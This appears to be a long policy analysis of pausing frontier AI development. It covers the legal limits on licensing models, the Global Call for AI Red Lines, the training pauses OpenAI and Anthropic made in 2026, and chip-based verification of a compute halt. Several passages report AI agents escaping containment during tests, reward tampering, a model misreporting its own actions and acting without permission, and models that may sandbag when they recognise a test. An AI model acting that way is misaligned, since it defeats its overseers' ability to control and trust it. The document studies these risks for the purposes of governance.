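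If so, a licence to release a model could count as a licence to speak. Courts allow such licences when the standards are clear, decisions are prompt, a judge can review them, and the government carries the burden of justifying a refusal. In drug approval, the applicant carries the burden instead. If an AI agency had to carry it, the agency might have to let a model through after an inconclusive test.

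The government could avoid this condition if a court found that the safety tests had nothing to do with the content of speech. Mark and Scher think that might work for tests of whether a model seeks power or deceives its developers. The argument would be harder to make for a test of whether the model explains how to make a biological weapon, since that concerns what the model says. If the argument failed, the government would need a compelling reason and a narrow rule. In 2010 the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving legal training to terrorist groups without requiring evidence that they were about to attack. Mark and Scher think that decision would help justify rules against biological weapons. But they think some judges may find loss of control, the fear behind most proposals for a halt, too abstract, which might make rules based on it the hardest to defend in court.

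Research bans like the one in MIRI's draft agreement would face a stricter test. To stop a publication in advance, the government has to show that publishing it would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. A judge accepted such an argument in 1979 and blocked a magazine article about how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information, so no higher court ruled on it.

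### Delay, capture and political control

The oldest objection to drug approval is that people die while they wait for it. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman estimated that the 1962 law had cut the number of new drugs by more than half. Other researchers replied that the decline had started before the law passed. Better evidence comes from 1992, when Congress let the FDA charge companies fees and hire more reviewers in return for meeting deadlines. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that the faster reviews saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life. They estimated that at most 56,000 years were lost to drugs that were approved under this system and later withdrawn.

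Faster review therefore seems to have been worthwhile overall, but the deadlines may have done some harm. Carpenter and two colleagues found, also in 2008, that drugs approved just before a deadline were several times more likely to be withdrawn later for safety reasons. FDA staff disputed some of the data. The main lesson for AI is probably that a regulator needs enough staff to review quickly. Philipson's calculation depends on the harm from a bad drug being limited and reversible, since a company can withdraw the drug, whereas a single catastrophic AI failure could outweigh all the time saved.

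Patients have also won exceptions. After protests by AIDS activists in the late 1980s, the FDA began approving some drugs for serious diseases on early signs of benefit, with further trials to follow. An AI regulator could similarly let hospitals or laboratories use a model while withholding general release.

Another worry is that large companies will capture the regulator. Industry fees now pay for more than half of the FDA's work on drugs. In 2021 the agency approved Aduhelm, an Alzheimer's drug, although none of its outside advisers had voted that the evidence showed it worked. Three of them resigned. Trials are also so expensive that small companies often sell a promising drug to a larger one before phase 3. The leading AI companies already spend so much on chips that testing would add little to their costs, but it could be a serious burden for universities and small developers unless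 the law exempted their models. Critics can point out that employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft helped write *Frontier AI Regulation*, and that all three companies might benefit if testing requirements held back smaller competitors.

Londoño's strongest concern is that a government could use the power to refuse models for political ends. It could punish a company it dislikes and, because people use AI to write and argue, influence what they say. The FDA's history partly supports this concern. In 2011 the health secretary, Kathleen Sebelius, overruled the agency's decision to let girls under 17 buy the emergency contraceptive Plan B without a prescription. But a federal judge reversed the restriction in 2013, partly because the FDA's scientists had put their reasons on record. Anthropic had no such record to take to court in June 2026 and negotiated privately with the White House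 to get its models back.

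## The Global Call for AI Red Lines

Under a red line, governments forbid a specific outcome, and developers can do everything else without asking permission. Drug regulation has the opposite default, since a company can't sell a drug until the FDA approves it. The best-known red-line proposal for AI is the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. Two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society, launched it in September 2025 during the United Nations General Assembly.

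The call asked governments to agree on international red lines and have them "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms" by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations have signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, the former Irish president Mary Robinson, and Ahmet Üzümcü, who used to run the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. Some signatories, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, work for companies that the red lines would bind. PauseAI and the Chinese AI company Z.ai also signed.

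The campaign doesn't endorse any particular line, and leaves the definitions to talks between scientists and diplomats. It does offer examples. The forbidden uses include:

- giving AI the authority to launch nuclear weapons;
- weapons that kill without meaningful human control;
- social scoring and mass surveillance;
- chatbots that pose as people;
- generating sexual images of children, or secretly manipulating them;
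- manipulating whole populations with AI that is more persuasive than human experts.

The forbidden behaviours are:

- hacking, where someone releases agents that could disrupt critical infrastructure and doesn't control them;
- helping to develop weapons of mass destruction;
- self-replication or significant self-improvement without explicit human authorisation;
- continuing to run when people have lost control and need to shut the system down.

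### Lines on use and lines on behaviour

A red line on how AI is used applies to the people who use it. If a dating site used chatbots that posed as human members, a customer could complain, an investigator could read the company's records, and a court could fine the company. Nobody would have to examine the model before it went on sale, and other businesses could keep using it as long as they told customers they were talking to a chatbot.

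A red line on AI behaviour concerns what a system can do, whoever is running it. Punishing a developer after its model has helped someone spread a virus doesn't undo the epidemic, so a regulator needs evidence about the model before the developer releases it.

Some of the campaign's examples don't fit this division neatly. The nuclear line is about use, but enforcing it after a launch would be useless. Inspectors would have to discover beforehand that a government had handed the launch decision to an AI, and nuclear powers are unlikely to let foreigners examine their command systems. The line on mass manipulation is also about use, but it applies only to systems whose persuasive ability "demonstrably" exceeds that of human experts, so someone would have to test that ability.

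### A ban on self-replication, step by step

The campaign's example would prohibit developing or deploying systems "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization". Like the stricter wording of ControlAI's ban on escape, it would apply to systems that have the ability, even if they never use it.

Suppose a company wants to test whether a coding agent it has trained could copy itself without permission. The agent would have to get its weights out of the company's servers, find computing power elsewhere, install itself there, and avoid being shut down. The company builds a mock network with dummy weights and fake money, tells the agent to attempt all four stages, and counts how often it succeeds.

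Suppose a company tests whether an agent can escape, and the agent fails in all 300 attempts. By the 3/n rule, its true success rate could still be as high as 1 in 100. If the company then ran the agent thousands of times a day, and ten runs a day tried to escape at that success rate, there would be about a 95 per cent chance of at least one escape within a month. The company would need a much longer test, and even that would show little if the agent recognised the test and failed on purpose.

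The company could argue instead that barriers on its servers would stop the agent. Whether a regulator accepted this argument would depend on how it read the word "capable". If the word covered anything the agent could do without the barriers, the regulator would ignore them. If the regulator did take barriers into account, the company would have to show that they worked everywhere the agent ran, including on customers' computers. A developer that publishes its weights couldn't show this, because the agent could download another copy of itself.

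The campaign would divide the checking between national regulators, which would license and audit advanced systems, and an international technical body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. CeSIA argues for such a body in *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA* because it expects companies to abandon, evade or ignore voluntary principles. The campaign's plan relies on licences, so it already resembles drug approval, at least for the most advanced systems.

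In the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, Chinese and Western scientists from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) put the burden of proof on developers, who should "convincingly demonstrate" that their systems won't cross a red line. The scientists would accept rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs, which differ greatly in strength.

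The campaign calls for severe penalties for a breach but doesn't specify any. If the company's test had found that the agent could copy itself, the company would presumably have to delete it or retrain it until it couldn't, since the ban also covers development. A penalty wouldn't remove any copies the agent had already made on servers abroad.

How much a developer has to prove depends on how diplomats word the line:

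| Rule | What breaks it | If tests are inconclusive |
|---|---|---|
| No agent may copy itself without permission | An unauthorised copy | The agent can go on sale |
| Nobody may release an agent that they know can do so | Release after a test in which it succeeds | The agent can go on sale |
| Nobody may release an agent without showing that it can't | Release without good enough evidence | The agent stays off the market |

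The last rule is a conditional halt for a single danger, with the burden of proof on the developer. A general-purpose model would also have to meet the rules on hacking, weapons and shutdown, which together come close to ControlAI's requirement that AI be bounded. Everything else would still be legal, but a company whose model can't meet these rules would benefit little from that.

### Red lines compared with a general halt

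MIRI's draft agreement would stop every training run above 10^24 FLOP, even one for a harmless translation model. A red line wouldn't affect that model but would forbid a small model that designs pathogens, which a developer might train with too little computation to reach MIRI's limit.

Red lines on how AI is used, such as a requirement to tell customers that they are talking to a machine, would cost most companies very little. Red lines on how AI systems behave would cost companies as much as producing the required evidence. If a regulator demanded evidence that nobody could supply, the cost would be close to that of a general halt.

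The campaign calls red lines the lowest common denominator on which states can agree. In its best example, the American and Chinese leaders agreed in 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. UNESCO's 193 member states have adopted a recommendation against social scoring and mass surveillance. Neither is a binding treaty, though, and the nuclear agreement was probably easy to reach because neither government wanted to hand that decision to AI.

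Other lines would be harder to agree on. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to remove its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons from a $200 million contract with the US Department of War. The governments that would enforce these two lines may be the ones that most want to cross them. The organisers report that the same six areas of danger came up at each of their workshops, but agreeing that hacking belongs on a list is much easier than agreeing on how much hacking ability to allow.

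The main weakness of any list is what it leaves out. The campaign warns about mass unemployment and deceptive AI, but none of its examples would prevent the unemployment or forbid a model to deceive its own developers. A compute limit also holds back dangers nobody has thought of, if they come from large models. The shutdown red line gives some of the same protection, because people could switch off a system that did something unforeseen if they noticed in time.

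### Achievable, but perhaps not enough

When the campaign began, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who runs CeSIA, argued that if countries can't agree on what they want from AI, "they must at least agree on what AI must never do" (quoted in holo.mg's *Global Call for AI Red Lines to End Big Tech Impunity*, 2025). Yoshua Bengio, a signatory, calls red lines a crucial step.

The organisers point out that countries have agreed on such bans before. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors have overseen the destruction of every declared stockpile, more than 72,000 tonnes. A coalition of smaller countries and campaigners also achieved a ban on landmines without the largest military powers. These precedents give more reason to hope that countries can agree on a ban than that a ban would work for AI. A model's ability to help a terrorist is harder to measure than the size of a chemical stockpile.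 A ban on self-replicating AI would also achieve little if the United States and China stayed out, whereas a landmine treaty protects people in the countries that join.

Other campaigners want to stop the AI race itself. Boero (2026), in *Une marche pour arrêter la course l’IA va traverser Paris*, reported that Pause IA, a French group, had called a march in Paris for 14 November 2026, from the American embassy to the Chinese one, to demand a treaty to stop the race. PauseAI's signature on the red lines call suggests that these campaigners consider red lines useful but insufficient. Andrea Miotti's objection to slower development would also apply to red lines, because companies could keep building towards superintelligence.

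None of the campaign's examples bans superintelligence by name. The red line on self-improvement would still allow a company to build it, because that line forbids only improvement that no human has authorised. The company could let its AI design a successor, have a manager approve the result, and repeat this until the AI surpassed everyone.

The other behaviour lines might still stop such a company. A superintelligence would almost certainly be able to copy itself, attack power grids and design weapons. Lines that forbid these abilities would therefore ban it in practice, while lines that forbid only the acts would let companies keep racing to build it. The disagreement between the two camps thus depends largely on wording that the campaign has left to diplomats. Bengio, Stuart Russell, Yuval Noah Harari and Stephen Fry evidently saw no conflict, since they signed this call and, a month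 later, the *Statement on Superintelligence*.

The organisers have since moved closer to the second camp. In the *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), published on 24 September, they joined AI Safety Connect in urging governments to limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

### What governments did before the deadline

CeSIA and The Future Society asked for working red lines by the end of 2026, but the route they suggested would by then produce only a General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations, or the launch of negotiations by a group of willing countries.

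Their plan relied partly on the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva in July 2026, which they hoped would produce a document defining a set of red lines. Representatives of 170 countries attended, according to *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm* (Donmez, 2026). Rein Tammsaar, a co-chair, called the risks very real but warned governments not to "stop the innovation". The next dialogue is in May 2027, after the campaign's deadline.

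UN officials supported parts of the campaign's list. In Geneva the secretary-general, António Guterres, called for a ban on weapons that select and kill people without human control. He also wanted companies to prove that any system open to children is safe, according to Geo News' *UN chief says world must not let AI 'vibe-code' humanity's future* (2026). This second demand replaces a prohibition with a requirement to prove safety before release. In November the French president, Emmanuel Macron, similarly said that governments should forbid uses of AI that endanger children, and that companies would accept audits and certification before children could use their models, according to Journal du Net's *Emmanuel Macron appelle à interdire l'IA présentant un risque pour les enfants* (2026).

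In September, the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, went further and called for agreed international red lines (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*). He also wanted independent verification, according to Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’* (2026). Türk can pressure governments but can't make them negotiate.

Two weeks later, 22 political leaders endorsed a Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, organised by Finland and Norway. They asked companies to test models before release, and UN members to explore an institution that could bring countries together when AI crosses "capability thresholds". Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the text isn't binding and sets no thresholds. The leaders of the United States, China, Britain and France did not sign. The next day President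 Trump told the General Assembly that his country "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026).

Britain and France signed the declaration that Macron arranged on 9 November. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine heads of state and government and nine companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. They promised common evaluation methods and better reporting of incidents, but the text lists no prohibitions. The closest it comes to a red line is the developers' promise to be able to shut down models "within their control", even during training. Those words exclude stolen and published copies, which would be the hardest to stop. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026) reports that CeSIA thought the declaration was too weak and that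 Google and Meta didn't sign. Neither did the United States or China, which had agreed to hold a separate dialogue with each other.

On 23 November, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to begin discussing a framework for managing AI risks (dpa-AFX, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*) and to finish it within a year (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). The talks could therefore last until late 2027, although the campaign's deadline was only five weeks away. He suggested starting with safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements (The Express Tribune, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026), all of which countries could agree on without prohibiting anything.

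### Did anything cross a proposed line in 2026?

The lines on use are the easiest to judge. In July, dpa-AFX's *At UN Summit UN Chief Calls For Far-reaching, Worldwide Controls On AI* described "killer robots" as already the norm on the battlefield. If that is accurate, armies have crossed the line on autonomous weapons, unless a person still had "meaningful" control over each killing. Guterres also complained about sexual deepfakes of girls, and making these crosses the line on child abuse material.

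The incidents involving frontier models are harder to judge. The leaders behind the September call wrote that AI systems had got round testing safeguards, exploited vulnerabilities and entered real-world systems without permission. The campaign's red line on hacking concerns the "uncontrolled release" of agents that could disrupt critical infrastructure. A developer could argue that it hadn't released the agents because they escaped during a test, but a regulator could just as reasonably count an escape as an uncontrolled release. Either way, someone would have to establish whether those agents could have disrupted a power grid or a hospital network, because breaking into a website doesn't show that they could.

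A break-in doesn't show that a model could copy itself, though breaking in might be one step towards doing so. If the red line forbids only self-copying, an intrusion without a copy doesn't cross it. If developers must show that their models are unable to copy themselves, these incidents would make that much harder to show. In 2026 no international body had the authority to decide whether the line had been crossed or whether developers had shown that their models lacked the ability, so the companies judged for themselves when to stop work and when to resume.

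## What AI companies required before lifting their own pauses

OpenAI and Anthropic each paused part of their own work in 2026 and later resumed most of it. Few other conditional halts on frontier AI have both begun and ended. These pauses were much smaller than the halts campaigners want.

### The pledges to pause

Anthropic published the first company framework of this kind, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It defined levels of AI capability and the safeguards each would need. If a model was about to reach a level before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause development and release until they were. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund), a commentary from the research group GovAI.

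METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that the early policies set conditions for halting both development and deployment. OpenAI's first framework had one threshold for release and another for further training, and thezvi welcomed this separation in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*. Under OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field needs adequate safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development.

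Anthropic's pledge was weaker than many people believed. Anthropic could lift a pause once the required safeguards existed, but it never clearly defined the safeguards for the more advanced levels. The first version of the policy also let Anthropic loosen its restrictions, but only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version let it do so if a competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic could therefore have ended a pause because of what a rival did, even if its own model was no safer.

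On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped the pledge in version 3.0 of the policy. It gave two main reasons:

- If Anthropic stopped alone, less careful companies could take the lead, and it would lose its ability to do safety research.
- Crossing a threshold could trigger a pause or very expensive safeguards, so the company had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed one.

Anthropic kept its existing safeguards but turned several stricter ones into recommendations for the whole industry. For example, it had promised that once a model could automate an entry-level researcher's work, it would provide an "affirmative case" that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels. It now recommends that all developers provide a "strong argument" about such risks at a higher threshold, but it doesn't commit to providing one itself. It also promised a public risk report every three to six months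 and a list of safety goals, which it says are not hard commitments.

Williams and Freund fear that Anthropic is now more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They argue that a pause would have been a credible warning to governments, while a report that admits to an unacceptable risk and then justifies release would attract less attention. They also worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises. They accept that no company can solve the problem of competition alone, and conclude that Anthropic should push harder for regulation. On balance, they prefer an honest policy to a pledge that Anthropic would probably have broken.

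Anthropic makes a good point about incentives, but that doesn't mean the company had to drop the pause. If a company can't be trusted to report that it has crossed a threshold, an outside body could decide whether it has.

### What stopped in 2026, and what restarted it

Most of the pauses that followed the summer's break-ins by AI models concerned reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error to earn a reward. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both saw this kind of training as part of the problem, because a model can learn to earn the reward by cheating or causing harm.

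| What stopped | Stated condition for resuming | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Stronger research environments and wider monitoring | Paused for two weeks, then continued on a smaller scale |
| OpenAI's largest planned training run | Tests of its safeguards and "more evidence of alignment" | Restarted on 28 August |
| Anthropic's higher-risk training environments | Automatic monitoring, plus manual review for some | Most training had resumed by 31 August |
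| OpenAI's training of its most capable models, in September | Confidence in additional safeguards | Resumed on 1 October |
| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | None | OpenAI cancelled the release |

OpenAI disclosed its two-week pause on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The pause seems to have been over by then, so nobody outside the company could have checked the conditions before training resumed. On 7 August, OpenAI had announced that its coming Astra model might have Critical hacking abilities and that it would slow the model's development. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), this could be the first time a frontier company had slowed its own model because of such abilities.

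OpenAI set a more demanding condition for restarting the largest run. It wanted to do smaller runs first, to see how models behaved and whether the safeguards worked, but it didn't specify how much evidence of alignment would be enough. It restarted the run ten days later. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that new safety and security requirements were in place. OpenAI had described some of the security requirements, such as stronger isolation from the internet, but it didn't report what the smaller runs had found.

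OpenAI published evidence about Astra itself. Researchers gave models very hard hacking tasks in a simulation, along with decoy systems they could attack instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, tried to reach the decoys in 56 per cent of tests, and Astra never did. This is a big improvement, though Astra may have recognised the decoys as a test. OpenAI also didn't report the number of trials, so a reader can't use the 3/n rule to work out how high Astra's true rate might be. The run OpenAI restarted was for future versions of Astra, which could behave differently.

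One of OpenAI's new rules puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue. When its monitoring system indicates that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, they are expected to stop the activity. An unclear result therefore leads to a halt, and campaigners want the same principle applied to AI development in general. That principle is much easier to apply to one training run, where stopping for an afternoon disrupts relatively little.

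### Anthropic's environments

In mid-August, Anthropic was still insisting that its safety measures were good enough that it did not need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). On 31 August, Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. A training environment is a set of tasks with their tools and scoring.

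Anthropic reopened these environments in stages. It built a classifier, a program that detects attempts to escape, and resumed most reinforcement learning once the classifier was running. Some environments had to wait for a person to review them, and others for a better version of the classifier. These conditions are more precise than a single restart date, but Anthropic did not name a detection rate the classifier had to reach.

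Anthropic had also paused outside organisations' tests of unreleased models' hacking abilities. To restart, the testers had to commit to a list of practices, which Anthropic published. They must check that the test environment is sealed, confirm that each task is solvable, tell the model what is off limits, and monitor it continuously. An outsider could check most of these practices, unlike a requirement for "more evidence of alignment".

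Anthropic had already imposed a similar freeze in April, two months after it dropped its pledge. It was creating training environments faster than it could check them, so for about a month it allowed changes to those in use only to test and fix them. It flagged more than 10 per cent for problems, and each of these needed a new certification before it could return to training. That spring the company also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and set strict criteria for each team to meet before returning to its old job.

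An experiment supports the decision to make better environments a release condition. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments in which cheating was possible. In simulations, the model tended to break out of its confinement and attack other systems, and was willing to tamper with its own reward. It misbehaved more than it had before this training, and more than several of Anthropic's public models. But the company found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, so an environment could pass review and still be flawed. Anthropic also doesn't think cheating in training is the only cause of misalignment.

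The blog post *Anthropic has some alignment problems* argues that both companies' measures were far narrower and shorter than what PauseAI means by a pause. Anthropic released a new model, Claude Fable 5.1, while some of its training environments were still closed.

### OpenAI's second pause

OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again in September after another containment failure. According to the Associated Press, it said it would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards in place. Whether that condition is met depends entirely on the company's own judgment.

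During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found weaknesses in almost every service that still connected those systems to the outside, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses and resumed training on 1 October, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The one restriction it kept is that models in training will have no internet access until OpenAI considers its safeguards adequate.

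OpenAI explained all this on 23 October, three weeks after it had restarted training. It reported finding no route to the internet that agents "could trivially exploit while concealing their activity". The word "trivially" doesn't rule out routes that a more capable model could find. A day earlier, the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research had reported several weaknesses from a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told them it had fixed those that affected its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI didn't need outside experts' approval to restart training.

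### The model that OpenAI didn't release

thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, a finished release candidate, in late September. The model was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and it more often acted without permission. Four weeks earlier, OpenAI had called GPT-6 Astra its most aligned model yet. Evidence about one version may not hold for the next, so a release condition would have to apply to each version separately.

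OpenAI set no condition for releasing GPT-6.1 Astra later. It planned to train the same base model further and use it for future models. Sam Altman called the decision not to release Astra part of the normal course of business, since users wouldn't have liked the model. OpenAI had both commercial and safety reasons to withhold it, so the case is weak evidence that a company would hold back a model that customers wanted.

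In November OpenAI was still citing GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model it was holding back. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review that a model must pass before it moves from research to staff use, and again before public release. An internal advisory group "may" review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them.

### Safety cases before training

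On 28 September OpenAI took a position closer to the campaigners'. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" and concedes that safety cases for AI are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

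卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, sets out what the documentation must cover:

- Alignment training: how the developer finds and repairs tasks that reward cheating, and whether the model changes its behaviour when it recognises a test.
- Containment: how it isolates the model, looks for ways out, and keeps records that nobody can alter.
- Monitoring: how it detects known kinds of misbehaviour, with an automatic pause if nobody responds to a priority alarm in time.

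A colleague then writes a dissenting report that looks for flaws in the argument, much like the "risk case" that Clymer and colleagues recommend, and the training team has to answer it. Next, senior leaders, including a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* notes that the leaders responsible for training are also accountable for the safety case in their performance reviews. The company must have a plan ready to pause every affected run if someone discovers a flaw that could invalidate the case.

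OpenAI's guidelines would create a real conditional halt, renewed for each run, with the burden of proof on the training team. Their main gap is that they set no maximum acceptable risk, so the reviewers could approve a run on whatever evidence satisfied them. Everyone with a veto also works for the company that wants the model. Auditors would get enough access to check the training team's case, but they couldn't stop the run. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that the guidelines also don't cover deployment. OpenAI was still putting them into practice when it published them.

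### Calls to slow the whole industry

Many people in the industry want companies to slow down together. *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter signed by 1,200 employees, asks for an international capacity to slow automated AI research. Someone would still have to decide when to use that capacity and when to stop using it. Some of Anthropic's leaders signed the letter, and the company wants a lawful and verifiable mechanism for coordinated pacing "as soon as possible".

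Dario Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, proposed three steps, according to the news agency ANI: outside evaluators working inside the companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic unilaterally committed to the first step, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. Such evaluators could supply the evidence for a release condition, but none of the three steps is a condition for speeding up again. Amodei wants companies to slow down, but he later rejected a pause outright.

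On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord on superintelligence. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. It is voluntary and has no legal force. It doesn't halt anything, so it needs no condition for lifting a pause.

On 1 December, OpenAI proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities, and show that their safeguards are adequate before crossing each limit. However, *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the proposal, notes that the company did not specify the exact threshold or how a developer would pass the check.

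According to ETV Bharat, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied in September that the industry didn't need a coordinated slowdown, and pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns. Companies did pause work in 2026 without any agreement, which partly supports his view. But the longest pause lasted weeks, and a company might find it much harder to stop for a year while its rivals kept going. Trump objected to a slowdown because of national competition, and said three days before he signed the accord that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

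## How long a halt could hold while evidence is gathered

The companies that paused work in 2026 resumed most of it within weeks, and no outsider had to check that they had stopped. A halt that continues until researchers can align a superintelligence might last decades, and each country would want to know that the others were still complying. Meanwhile, better algorithms would let developers do more with whatever computation the halt allowed.

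### Finding the chips

MIRI's draft agreement has the most detailed plan for enforcement. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips would have to be at a site that inspectors can monitor. Large data centres could stay where they are, but owners of small clusters would move their chips to a monitored site and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

A data centre with hundreds of thousands of chips uses as much electricity as a small city, and satellites can detect its power lines and waste heat. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors also visit aluminium smelters, which draw similar amounts of power and could hide a data centre. Smaller sites are harder to find, but training a model at one takes longer. The last column of this table uses 5 × 10^26 FLOP, probably about the size of the largest training runs of 2025 and 500 times the draft's ceiling.

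| H100 chips | How hard to find | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Time to reach 5 × 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Easy | 3 hours | 2 months |
| 10,000 | Probably fairly easy | 1 day | 1.6 years |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 12 days | 16 years |
| 100 | Perhaps difficult | 4 months | 160 years |

A hidden cluster of 100 chips could therefore exceed the ceiling within months, but it couldn't come near the 2025 frontier without much better algorithms. At first, the halt could hold even with a few undetected clusters of this size. A secret site with 10,000 chips would be far more serious. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China, so sales records alone won't account for every chip.

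The draft gives countries 120 days to gather all the clusters it covers, but in an appendix Scher and colleagues expect the smallest ones, with 16 to 100 chips, to take about two years. Police would look for these small clusters by tracing sales, offering to buy chips and posing as smugglers.

New chips are easier to track because so few companies can make them. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML builds the machines that print them. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a declared data centre. This will get harder as China develops its own supply chain. In November 2026 the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said Chinese companies were ordering few of the Nvidia chips they were allowed to buy because China was building its own, though he thought China was many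 years behind (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

### Checking what the chips are doing

Inspectors at a declared site can already count its chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes that they also check each chip's unique identifier and compare the site's electricity use with what those chips should draw. Excess power use could reveal undeclared chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests adding tamper-evident cameras, which nuclear inspectors already use.

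It is harder to tell what the chips are computing. Power use may show whether they are training a model or running a finished one, but this is still a research question. Inspectors could also repeat part of a declared job and check that they get the same result. A cruder method is to connect the chips with slow cables. This would largely prevent training, because with 2025 methods chips need to exchange data much faster to train a model than to run one.

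Fewer inspectors would be needed if chips could report or limit their own use. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that developing mechanisms that could resist a capable government would take two to five years, and in 2025 they knew of no significant progress. Until such chips exist, inspectors would have to stay on site, or owners would have to switch their chips off.

The draft allows lighter physical access at sensitive sites such as military data centres, with more automated checks, because few governments would let foreign inspectors walk through an intelligence agency. But a government that wanted to cheat would probably do it at one of these sites.

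### Interviews, whistleblowers and surprise inspections

A secret project needs skilled people as well as chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom a few hundred are probably critical to frontier work. American and Chinese officials could interview them and track who employs them. Governments could also pay them to do other work, as an international centre did for Soviet nuclear scientists in the 1990s.

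The draft would protect whistleblowers and their families from retaliation, cancel confidentiality agreements that stop them from reporting violations, and have member countries offer them asylum. Whistleblowers matter most when developers spread the work over many small clusters, which satellites would miss. An engineer in a secret military project would still take an enormous risk, because they might not be able to leave the country to claim asylum.

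A country that suspected a hidden site could request a surprise inspection, and the host would have to open the site within 24 hours. But the Executive Council must approve each inspection unanimously, so the United States and China could each block inspections on their own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which MIRI used as its model, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's council vote to stop it. The American and Chinese intelligence services would still watch each other, and a veto would itself look suspicious.

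### How better algorithms weaken a compute limit

Anson Ho and colleagues, in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), estimated that the computation needed for a given performance had been halving about every eight months, or falling nearly threefold a year. Their range of 5 to 14 months corresponds to a fall of 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold a year. In early 2025, Dario Amodei guessed that the fall was about fourfold a year.

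If the requirement falls by a factor of r each year, a run after t years does what a run r^t times larger would have done at the start. At threefold a year, a run at the draft's ceiling would after five years match

10^24 × 3^5 ≈ 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP

To find how long a gap of size G takes to close, divide the logarithms:

t = ln G / ln r

For a 500-fold gap at threefold a year, this gives 6.21/1.10, or about 5.7 years.

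| Yearly fall in computation needed | What 10^24 FLOP matches after five years | Years to close a 500-fold gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold | 1.9 × 10^25 | 10.6 |
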